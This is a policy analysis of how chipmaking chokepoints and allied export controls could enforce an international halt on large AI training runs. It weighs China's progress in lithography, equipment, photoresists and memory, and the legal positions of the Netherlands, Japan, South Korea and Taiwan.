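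The draft lets the body's director change the FLOP limits and the cluster limit at once when delay would be dangerous. After 30 days the change lapses unless the United States and China both approve it. Either government could therefore restore a limit that inspectors thought unsafe. It would be safer to keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments agreed to lift it. The director could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless either government objected.

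## Choosing which chipmaking machines and software to cover

A state with its own advanced chip factory can make the AI chips that others refuse to sell it, so the supply condition also has to cover the means of making them. A factory builds chips on a wafer layer by layer, using machines that deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the film and check the result. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these rounds.

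Five companies dominate chipmaking machinery: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States, Europe and Japan accounted for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the American Action Forum.

China is trying harder than any other country to replace these suppliers, so its progress is the best guide to how long a determined non-member would need to do the same. Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The share was over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measurement and 18% for lithography, the printing step. Most of the lithography purchases were for older chips or for packaging.

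### EUV machines

ASML's EUV machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors then focus the light onto the wafer. Each machine has more than 100,000 components and costs over $200 million. No EUV machine has legally entered China, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. They used parts from old ASML machines and relied on former ASML staff. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by August 2026. The Chinese government wants it to make chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

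The light source is one of the obstacles to building an EUV machine in China. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts, and a group in Harbin has reached about 100. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it said had 90% Chinese components (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). At that power, exposing a wafer would take roughly forty times as long as with ASML's source. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), a South Korean EUV specialist says that Beijing may publicise such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions are futile.

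The most careful estimate of when China could make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines is in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which bases its dates on ASML's history. The industry took 23 years to go from starting commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm chips made with EUV in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when Beijing made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, and adding 23 years to 2021, when serious work began, gives 2044. A second method treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 and gives 2037 to 2039.

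A forecast based only on ASML's history could easily be wrong. China already knows which approach worked for ASML, so it can skip the ones that failed, and AI tools could speed up the engineering. But Chinese makers of mirrors, lasers and materials have much less experience than ASML's suppliers had. The bank UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

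All these dates are for machines that a business could use profitably. A government that wanted a few thousand chips for one banned training run could accept a slow machine that wasted most of its wafers. The relevant date for a halt is therefore probably closer to Beijing's target for first chips than to 2037.

### Older lithography and repeated exposures

The generation before EUV uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML sells them for nearly $90 million each and has 98.7% of the market, and Japan's Nikon has the rest.

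A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the optics collect. The factor k falls as engineers push the process harder, but it cannot go below 0.25. With k at 0.3, an immersion machine (wavelength 193 nanometres, aperture 1.35) prints a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres, and a standard EUV machine (wavelength 13.5 nanometres, aperture 0.33) prints about 12.

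A chipmaker without EUV can get finer patterns by splitting one layer into several and printing each part between the lines of the last. Four immersion exposures bring the half-pitch down to about 11 nanometres. This method, called multipatterning, is how TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018. (Names such as "7 nm" are labels for a generation and no longer describe any actual dimension.)

Multipatterning takes more machine time, and each extra exposure adds a chance of error. If a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure, with its etching, succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of chips survive with one exposure per layer and about 67% survive with four. Real yields depend on many other factors, but the added time and errors are why the method costs more and gets harder with each generation.

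China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, depends on this method. It made its 7 nm chips with ASML machines that it stockpiled before the restrictions, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. It has since made a phone chip for Huawei on a newer process, though AI Futures Project judges that SMIC has not reached a workable yield at 5 nm.

SMIC's output is small by American standards. Huawei will probably make AI chips equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, against about 6.9 million for American companies, according to an Institute for Progress estimate. The estimate appears in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), a former White House official's testimony to the Senate. A share of 1% to 2% would leave Huawei far behind in a race, but it would be a lot of computing power under a halt. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, 62,000 of them working together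 would reach the drafts' 10^24 FLOP limit in under five hours.

China is also starting to build immersion machines. Reports in July 2026 said that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, would make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The *Financial Times* later reported a target of 12 by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that the reports name different producers, so the numbers may not describe the same programme. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year. SMIC is testing the Chinese machines on simpler chips and still relies on ASML for production.

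UBS expects China to make immersion machines in volume within two to five years. AI Futures Project expects China to reach large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines between 2032 and 2038. That is a harder milestone, so both forecasts could be right.

Overlay, which is how closely one exposure lines up with the last, is a better measure than wavelength for deciding which immersion machines to reserve for members. Ordinary factories use DUV too, so drafters cannot rely on wavelength alone. Multipatterning fails without good overlay, and American rules already use it to sort immersion machines, with the strictest controls at 1.5 nanometres or less. The condition should also cover upgrades, since a supplier can improve the overlay of a machine it has already sold.

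### Etching, deposition and measurement

Etching machines cut the pattern into the film, and deposition machines lay down the next film. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead both markets. Multipatterning needs many extra rounds of etching and deposition, so denying a state these machines also limits what it can make with older lithography machines.

China is furthest ahead here. Naura, its biggest toolmaker, became the world's fifth-largest equipment company by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA. AMEC, another Chinese toolmaker, says its etchers can serve 5 nm production. But Chinese toolmakers are strongest at 28 nm and larger, and Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* reports that their machines cannot yet replace American and European ones for advanced chips.

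The memory maker YMTC shows how quickly a restricted company can switch to domestic equipment. It had bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. Four years later, it is moving to factories equipped mostly with Chinese machines. YMTC makes flash memory, which depends more on deep etching than on the finest lithography, so a maker of AI processors would find the change harder.

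Measurement and inspection machines find defects and misaligned layers before a factory wastes weeks on a bad wafer. KLA dominates this market. A factory can run without the best machines, but its engineers take longer to find out why chips fail, which matters most when they are trying to raise a low yield.

HBM production relies on the same processes. Manufacturers etch vertical holes through each memory die, fill them with metal and bond the dies into a stack. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950PR chip would use HBM of its own design, which moves 1.6 terabytes a second, about half the speed of the H100's memory. The chip went on sale in early 2026, so China has at least a modest substitute for Korean HBM, though it can't match the leading makers' volume or speed.

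### Photoresists and other materials

Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu make most advanced photoresists. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese producers hold less than 1% of the market even for DUV resists and have barely begun work on EUV resists. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies unveil a swathe of breakthrough chipmaking innovations at tradeshow* reports that one Chinese company, Skyverse, has filed patents on tin-oxide resists similar to JSR's EUV products, but making a product that performs consistently from batch to batch takes much more work than filing a patent.

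Resists are useful to control because factories use them up and most keep for only about a year, so a state cannot stockpile enough for a decade. But they ship in small bottles through many distributors, which makes them far easier to smuggle than a bus-sized lithography machine. Resists for EUV would be the easiest to control, because only factories with EUV machines need them.

### Design software and the 2025 test

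Engineers use electronic design automation software to turn a description of a chip into the patterns that a factory prints, since they cannot place billions of transistors by hand. They also use it to check that the chip will work. The world market leaders are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm based in Oregon. China's largest supplier, Empyrean, covers only part of the process for advanced chips.

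On 23 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security began sending letters that required the three firms to get licences for sales to China. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts and stopped sales and support in China. On 2 July the bureau withdrew the letters as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its limits on exports of rare earths, the metals in many magnets and motors. A narrower 2022 control on software for designing the newest type of transistor stayed in force.

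The restriction lasted 40 days before China's counter-pressure over rare earths got it lifted. It showed that Washington could stop sales by all three suppliers within days without asking an ally, which it cannot do with lithography. It showed very little about how long China could manage without the software, because designing an advanced chip takes a year or more and customers still had copies on their computers. A supplier state that means to deny software to non-members for years would first need sources of rare earths outside China.

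Software is also the easiest of these goods to copy. Pirated versions don't get updates with the design rules that each new factory process needs, but they still work for older processes. AI Futures Project expects coding agents to help with the millions of lines of code in lithography machines, and these agents could also help Chinese firms write design software. Software controls therefore seem more useful for slowing new designs than for keeping a non-member from making chips it has already designed.

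### Parts and servicing

Lithography machines need constant maintenance because their light sources wear out, their optics drift and their software needs correction. ASML's engineers do much of this work at the customer's factory. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML machines already in China produce all of the country's advanced chips. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Chinese toolmakers would need nine years to replace those alone at 20 a year, the rate planned for 2027, so refusing parts and maintenance could cut chip output sooner than refusing new machines.

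How much sooner depends partly on how fast machines fail without servicing, which nobody knows. If a factory had 20 immersion machines and a fifth of those still working failed each year, about ten would still work after three years. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market, and they could also strip some machines to repair others. When American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC in October 2022, the company kept producing, though Dutch and Japanese suppliers could still serve it.

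The new Chinese machines depend on foreign parts too. Yuliangsheng, the start-up that developed the DUV machine, reportedly uses projection lenses from Germany's Zeiss, which says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from second-hand machines. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for DUV light sources. Component delays have reportedly held this year's output to about five machines. A condition covering complete machines but not lenses, lasers and spare parts would help non-members build the substitutes it was meant to delay. Feith says the main gap in today's controls is the parts and servicing that Dutch and Japanese firms still supply. The MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking equipment, would ban servicing for China's leading chipmakers.

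### How long denial would last

The table ranks the chokepoints by how long a determined state of China's size would probably need to replace them. Only the two lithography rows are based on published forecasts. The others are rough judgements from market shares and ease of copying.

| Chokepoint | China's position in 2026 | How long denial might last | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
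| EUV machines | Prototype, no working chips | Late 2030s for commercial output, perhaps early 2030s for a few chips | Already in force |
| Immersion DUV machines, parts and servicing | 5 to 12 machines this year, with foreign parts | About 2030 for machines, mid-2030s for 7 nm chips at scale | Months to a few years |
| Advanced photoresists | Under 1% of the market for DUV resists | Five years or more | Within about a year |
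| Measurement and inspection | 25% of purchases | About five years | Gradually, through lower yields |
| HBM and the machines to stack it | Huawei's own HBM, half the H100's speed | A few years | Within months, once stocks ran out |
| Design software | Partial substitutes | A few years, less with pirated copies | At the next new design |
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% of purchases | Little at 28 nm, a few years for advanced chips | When a factory expands |

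Smaller states would need much longer, and most could not do it at all. A cut-off would last for them as long as the suppliers, including China, kept to it.

Critics of export controls argue that denying China equipment shortens these periods by giving Chinese toolmakers a captive market. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, and that its drive for self-reliance predates the chip restrictions. Both are partly right, since Beijing set its goals early, but Chinese factories preferred foreign machines while they could get them, and the domestic share more than tripled in the three years after the controls of October 2022. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers. An offer to renew supply in return for joining a halt would therefore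 become less attractive to Chinese chipmakers each year.

### What a member could buy

The two halt drafts require a separate decision on every equipment sale because a member could keep its factory after leaving the agreement. Suppose a member withdraws and keeps a factory that can make 7 nm chips. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. If only a third of them work, 100 wafers give 2,000 chips. If each runs at a third of an H100's speed, together they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. Low yields would therefore not stop the state, though the factory would need a few months to process the wafers and the state would also need memory for the chips.

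Members should therefore be able to buy EUV machines only for factories that already run them, which are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland. Barnett warns that a more scattered supply chain would be hard to reverse. A member without such a factory would have to buy its chips, so it would need a firm promise of deliveries in exchange.

Machines for chips coarser than 28 nm could go to any member without a special decision. Cars, appliances and power equipment need these chips, and the machines are poorly suited to making AI accelerators.

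Immersion lithography machines are hard to classify because the same model can print 28 nm chips with one exposure per layer and 7 nm chips with several. One example is ASML's NXT:1980Di, which China can still buy under Dutch rules. The regime could approve such a machine for a named factory and a named kind of chip, then check how the factory used it. Inspectors could detect the use of several exposures per layer, called multipatterning, because it increases the total exposures per wafer and requires extra etching and deposition machines. They could compare the machine's logs with the factory's declared output and refuse permission for an equipment list that only made sense for 7 nm production.

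Suppliers could also keep some control over every factory they equip. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely, and other makers could build in the same feature. Suppliers could also lease machines instead of selling them, issue software keys that expire after a year, let only their own engineers do maintenance, and deliver resists and spare parts quarterly. A factory on these terms would start to fail within a year or two of being cut off. That is too slow to prevent a quick run of 100 wafers, so a state that gave notice of withdrawal would still have to let inspectors remove or disable its machines. Suppliers should hold deliveries to the normal rate as soon as they receive notice, so that the state can't build up a stock during its 12-month notice period.

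The rules should also cover old machines, because China built its EUV prototype partly from machines that other factories had discarded. Members should report every advanced machine they sell, scrap or strip for parts, just as they would report a shipment of new ones, and the original maker should have the first right to buy it back.

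## Getting the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to apply the condition

Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies make the lithography machines, the photoresists and most of the high-bandwidth memory that a supply condition would reserve for members. The United States claims authority over many of these goods because they contain American technology, but it relies on its allies to license sales, check shipments and restrict the engineers who service the machines. All three governments already restrict some chip technology, but their laws differ, and so do the losses they risk.

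### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has ASML, which makes all EUV machines and nearly all immersion machines, and ASM International, a leader in atomic layer deposition, a technique that builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time.

Dutch controls rest on the EU's dual-use regulation of 2021. A common list names the goods that need a licence to leave the EU, and Article 9 lets a member state add others for reasons of public security or human rights. EUV machines are on the common list, so the Dutch government could keep them out of China by withholding a licence. It used Article 9 to control other tools. Since September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines, and the same rule covers some deposition machines. The government added two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, in September 2024, and some measurement and inspection machines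 in April 2025. Officials review each application separately, so Chinese factories that make older chips can still receive 1980i machines.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), down from more than a third in 2024. Based on total sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter, that would be about €2.3 billion a quarter. A proposed American ban puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

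ASML could survive that loss, since demand for AI chips has more than doubled its quarterly profit in a year, to €5 billion. The halt itself might cost it more, because much of that demand comes from companies racing to train larger models, and Scher and colleagues' proposal would let the regime cap the world's output of AI chips. ASML could then lose orders from Taiwan and South Korea as well as from China.

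The Dutch government has also recently faced Chinese retaliation. On 30 September 2025 it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there, and European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The government suspended its order in November. A Dutch minister asked to cut off China completely will want to know who would share the cost of any further retaliation.

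### Japan

Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition machines, as well as nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with photoresist for EUV lithography. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines for older chips, and Japanese chemical companies make most advanced photoresists.

Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Japan's economy ministry can require a licence to export goods that could undermine international peace and security. In July 2023 it extended this requirement to 23 categories of chipmaking equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The rule covers every destination without naming a target. Exporters can use a simpler blanket licence for 42 friendly countries and territories, but need individual licences for sales to China. The ministry has added a few more items since.

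The 23 categories do not cover photoresists sold to China, but Japan has restricted photoresist exports to South Korea before. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Tokyo began to require individual licences for exports of EUV resists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, citing security concerns about how Korean buyers handled such goods. It restored the old terms in 2023. Korean factories kept running in the meantime, partly because Samsung could buy resist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. A supply condition would therefore have to cover the foreign plants of Japanese materials firms too.

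Japan has more to lose in China than the Netherlands does. China bought about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in early 2024 and accounted for roughly 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. Japanese industry also depends on Chinese rare earths. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users.

### South Korea

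South Korea's main contribution is HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung. Its government has not itself banned HBM sales to China, but the American foreign direct product rule has restricted them since December 2024.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires the trade ministry to list goods that need a licence for reasons of international peace and national security. The ministry has to follow the lists of the international export control groups or, since 2024, comparable cooperation among several governments, which makes it hard for South Korea to act alone. A separate law requires companies to seek approval or notify the government before they transfer certain memory technologies abroad, but it protects know-how and does little to control finished chips.

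South Korea's largest exposure is its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes about 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi and more flash memory in Dalian. These plants need American equipment, and Washington's permission to receive it. In October 2022 Washington gave the two companies a one-year exemption from its new export controls, and a year later it made the exemption indefinite. In August 2025 it announced that the exemption would end on 31 December, then reportedly approved a year's supply of equipment for 2026. American officials said they wanted the plants to keep operating but would not let them expand or upgrade.

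If China stayed outside the halt, a strict supply condition would cut these factories off from equipment and parts. The case for doing so is that inspectors could not visit them, and the skills that make good DRAM also help with HBM. But closing them quickly would disrupt the world's supply of ordinary memory. The American terms for 2026 offer a compromise, in which the factories get spare parts and like-for-like replacements for a fixed number of years while the companies move production home.

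South Korea also sells heavily to Chinese customers. In 2024, about a third of its chip exports went to mainland China and nearly a fifth went to Hong Kong. Samsung's sales to China that year were about ₩65 trillion. Purchases by American AI companies have grown so much since then that China's share is probably lower now.

All three governments would find the condition much easier to accept if China joined the halt at the start. Few countries outside the alliance have factories that can use advanced equipment, so China accounts for most of the sales at stake. If China joined, ASML and Tokyo Electron could sell it more than they can today, subject to the stricter terms for machines. Otherwise, they would lose that market and face Chinese retaliation.

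### What has moved the allies so far

In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on equipment for China, which they never published. It led to Japan's controls on 23 categories of equipment and the first Dutch rule. The United States had imposed its own controls in October 2022, but the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect nine and eleven months later. Chinese buyers used the gap, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Governments can move faster, as the Dutch did in September 2024 with a rule that took effect the day after publication.

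The Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the Cold War embargo committee, is an existing supplier group. Its 42 members keep a common control list, which is why EUV machines were already controlled when the Dutch government needed to refuse to export one. But each member decides its own licences, and any member can block a change to the list. Russia is a member, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 the others have had trouble updating the list, so they have adopted matching controls separately. In 2024 the United States began to waive some of its licence requirements for countries with matching controls, and in November 2025 the EU added several items that Wassenaar members could not agree on to the EU's common control list.

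Claiming American jurisdiction over allies' exports has worked fastest. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over sales of ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines to certain Chinese factories, because the machines contain American parts. Eleven months later the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its foreign direct product rule to more equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea. The exemption rewarded allies that ran their own controls. In both cases Washington got more cooperation by letting allies take over the licensing than it could have got by claiming jurisdiction alone.

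### What the MATCH Act would add

The MATCH Act would add a deadline to this pattern. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists ASML, Nikon and Canon as the Act's main targets and gives its stated purpose as closing the gaps that disadvantage American toolmakers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

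The text before the committee that day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the steps:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies identify the "chokepoint" machines and the Chinese and other adversary factories to cover. One test is whether any adversary country makes a comparable machine in volume.
2. Meanwhile, diplomats ask allied suppliers to ban sales of those machines to adversary countries, and to restrict all supplies and servicing for the listed factories.
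3. By day 240 the agencies certify that every allied supplier has done this, or name those that have not. The Commerce Department can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. For any ally on the list, the United States imposes its own controls on that country's exports. These can reach a foreign machine with any American content at all, or one containing a chip that American technology helped to make.
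5. The United States may lift the controls once the ally adopts equivalent rules, and must restore them within 60 days if the ally weakens those rules.

FDD Action notes that the bills as introduced gave allies 150 days. If the April version became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension. That is again long enough for Chinese factories to stock up, and the extension clause reflects that risk.

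The threat is credible because ASML gets light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer, and the bill would let Washington restrict how such parts are used. The threat has also united the Dutch government and Brussels against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, and then announced a direct appeal to Congress. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell reports. Large EU states and the European Commission have backed the Dutch, and The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes preparations in Brussels in case the bill passes.

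The Dutch and American governments agree on keeping the most advanced equipment for AI chips out of China, according to ifeng's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026). They disagree about sales and servicing of machines for older chips, and about who decides. Sjoerdsma said that cooperation should be voluntary and between equals. Apart from an end to servicing, a supply condition limited to equipment for advanced chips would require little that the Dutch government has refused in principle. But it would be hard to get the Dutch to accept the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it lets the United States and China make the decisions about ASML's sales.

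| Method | What it has produced | Speed | Weakness for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Japan's 23 categories, the first Dutch rule | 9 to 11 months | Buyers stock up during the talks |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | A common list that covers EUV machines | Years | Russia can block changes, and members license as they like |
| American jurisdiction | Limits on Korean HBM, Dutch licensing of two older machines | Weeks for the American rule, 11 months for the Dutch one | Resentment, and a reason to design out American parts |
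| MATCH Act | No law yet, and open Dutch and EU opposition | 240 to 300 days | Expires after five years |

A halt regime could borrow the bill's structure by replacing the list of adversary countries with a list of non-members. As written, though, the bill could obstruct a halt. The Netherlands might escape American controls by banning sales to China, and China might later join the halt and pass its inspections. If ASML then resumed deliveries to China, American agencies could find that the Dutch had weakened their rules and would then have to reimpose the controls. The bill would need an exception for members of a halt regime.

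Coercion also works less well for a halt than for today's export controls. The United States can use its jurisdiction to make ASML stop shipping, but not to make the Dutch government admit inspectors, register its chip clusters or ban AI research. A halt needs members who accept those duties willingly. American jurisdiction is better suited to filling gaps after the suppliers have agreed, for instance when no ally's control list covers a small component maker.

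### Whether existing law allows it

All three countries' main export controls are based on security, but a supply condition would block sales to buyers whose governments had not joined the treaty, and many of those buyers would be harmless. A Dutch official could plausibly argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens public security, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 1995 that a serious disturbance to the peaceful coexistence of nations can affect a member state's security. It would be much harder to argue that a Brazilian bank threatens public security.

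A binding halt agreement would provide better grounds in each country:

- **Netherlands:** Article 15 of the EU regulation tells licensing authorities to weigh their international commitments, including treaties they have ratified. Trade policy belongs largely to the EU, so the EU itself would probably have to join the agreement, as it joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone.
- **Japan:** Article 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act has a separate clause that lets the government require approval for exports in order to carry out treaty obligations. Japan already controls exports of ozone-depleting chemicals this way.
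- **South Korea:** Article 11 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict or ban exports to fulfil treaty duties.

Servicing is the main gap in EU law, and a serious one because Chinese factories depend on ASML's engineers for maintenance. The EU regulation covers technical assistance mostly where the equipment may serve weapons programmes or a military use in a country under an arms embargo, so stopping those engineers from maintaining a civilian factory would probably take new legislation.

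The governments would therefore find it difficult to apply the condition before a halt treaty existed. They could still prepare now by requiring licences, on security grounds, for HBM, resists, spare parts and servicing, and deciding applications case by case. When the treaty took effect, they would only need to change the policy for granting licences.

### Pax Silica

The United States has already gathered most of the supplier states in one initiative. On 12 December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. The Korea Times (2025) describes the aim as a "trusted" supply chain for AI and critical minerals, as Washington seeks to counter China's influence in both. The United Arab Emirates has since joined. The Netherlands signed on 23 June 2026, and *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML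 export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same visit. The European Commission signed for the EU that week. Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

Members have promised to cooperate on supply chains, investment and economic security. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the declaration as non-binding, so it does not entitle members to chips or oblige them to refuse sales, copy each other's export controls or limit their own AI development. The Dutch signed while opposing a bill that would make them match American controls, so they clearly did not think they had agreed to match them. A non-binding text also could not activate the treaty clauses in Japanese and South Korean export law.

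Many of the same governments are still committed to spreading advanced AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which Government.nl published on 10 November 2026, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global", but it opens with the aim of making AI safe and "widely available to all".

Pax Silica would still be a useful place for suppliers to do the preparatory work. Its members could agree on a common list of goods, tell one another about refused licences so that no company picks up a rival's lost sale, and set up a fund for members that suffer retaliation. But it would be a poor place for the condition itself, because China is not a member and would have little reason to accept inspections in return for access to a club that Washington formed to reduce dependence on China. The supplier states could instead put their obligations in a protocol to the halt agreement.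 The protocol would be open to any member of the agreement and would give each government a vote on exports of its own companies' machines. It should take effect on the day they sign it, so that buyers do not get another nine months to stock up.

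## Taiwan: the main chipmaker and its unusual legal position

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory, but nearly all advanced AI processors come from TSMC, whose newest factories are in Taiwan. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan, the supplier a halt regime would need most, might therefore be unable to sign the treaty creating that regime.

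### Where TSMC makes its chips

TSMC earned 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Those figures cover every kind of chip. For the advanced processors in AI chips, the notes to the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put TSMC's share at around 90%. According to the notes, most AI chips are made with versions of its 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. Newer designs are moving to 3 nm.

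TSMC does not publish its AI chip output by location, but the processes it runs in each place show how much of that output depends on Taiwan. The plans below come from its October 2026 earnings call.

| Location | In production | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2 nm, 3 nm, 5 nm and older, with nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging | Two more 3 nm plants, in early 2027 and early 2028, and 1.4 nm chips in 2028 |
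| Arizona | 4 nm | 3 nm from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 12 to 28 nm | 3 nm in 2028 |

Over the next few years TSMC will build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. It is also considering building in Texas. Its foreign plants cost more to run, and it expects them to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years.

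Packaging is even more concentrated. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC's target for CoWoS, the method that joins processor and memory, is 125,000 wafers a month. The first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, which Nvidia showed in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor are planning packaging plants in Arizona, but until those open, a blockade of Taiwan would hold up many American-made chips too.

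### What Taiwan can withhold

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic high-tech goods. The government bases its list of these goods on the EU's, although Taiwan belongs to none of the international export control groups. It also keeps a list of foreign organisations that need extra scrutiny, and in June 2025 it added 601 names, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. American rules already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so the listing mattered more for smaller Taiwanese companies, some of which had reportedly helped to build factories linked to Huawei.

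Taiwan has also used chips in a dispute about its own status. In September 2025, after South Africa tried to move Taiwan's liaison office out of the capital and downgrade it, Taipei announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including chips, would need prior approval. It suspended the measure within days to allow talks. Since Taiwan was willing to restrict chip exports over the treatment of a liaison office, it would probably expect something in return for enforcing a halt.

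Another set of rules keeps the newest technology in Taiwan. Transferring key chip technology to China without authorisation can bring up to 12 years in prison. Officials also limit what TSMC may make abroad. They used to describe the limit as one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan, but since late 2025 they have described it as two generations behind. TSMC's 3 nm plant in Arizona is due to open almost five years after the company began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan.

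### How foundries check their customers

TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024, analysts found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and then stopped supplying it. The House Select Committee on China says exports to poorly vetted designers let Huawei obtain millions of such dies.

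A foundry may not know what the finished product will do. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance. A customer can also order a modest die, then pay a packaging company to build it into a much more powerful product. The Bureau of Industry and Security had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits.

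The bureau responded in January 2025 with the presumption that processors made at 16 nm or finer are controlled AI chips. Foundries can overcome it in three ways:

- **Trusted designer:** The customer is one of 33 approved designers, such as Nvidia, Apple or Taiwan's MediaTek, or has temporary "authorised" status.
- **Foundry packaging:** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
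- **Approved packager:** One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the count.

Authorised status is for designers based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, with no parent company in China or another embargoed country. The foundry must vet them and report their orders to the US government every quarter. Its vetting form covers warning signs such as a customer who seems to be overpaying, or a freight company listed as the final destination. To keep the status, designers must apply for full approval. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026, after which applicants can remain authorised for 180 days.

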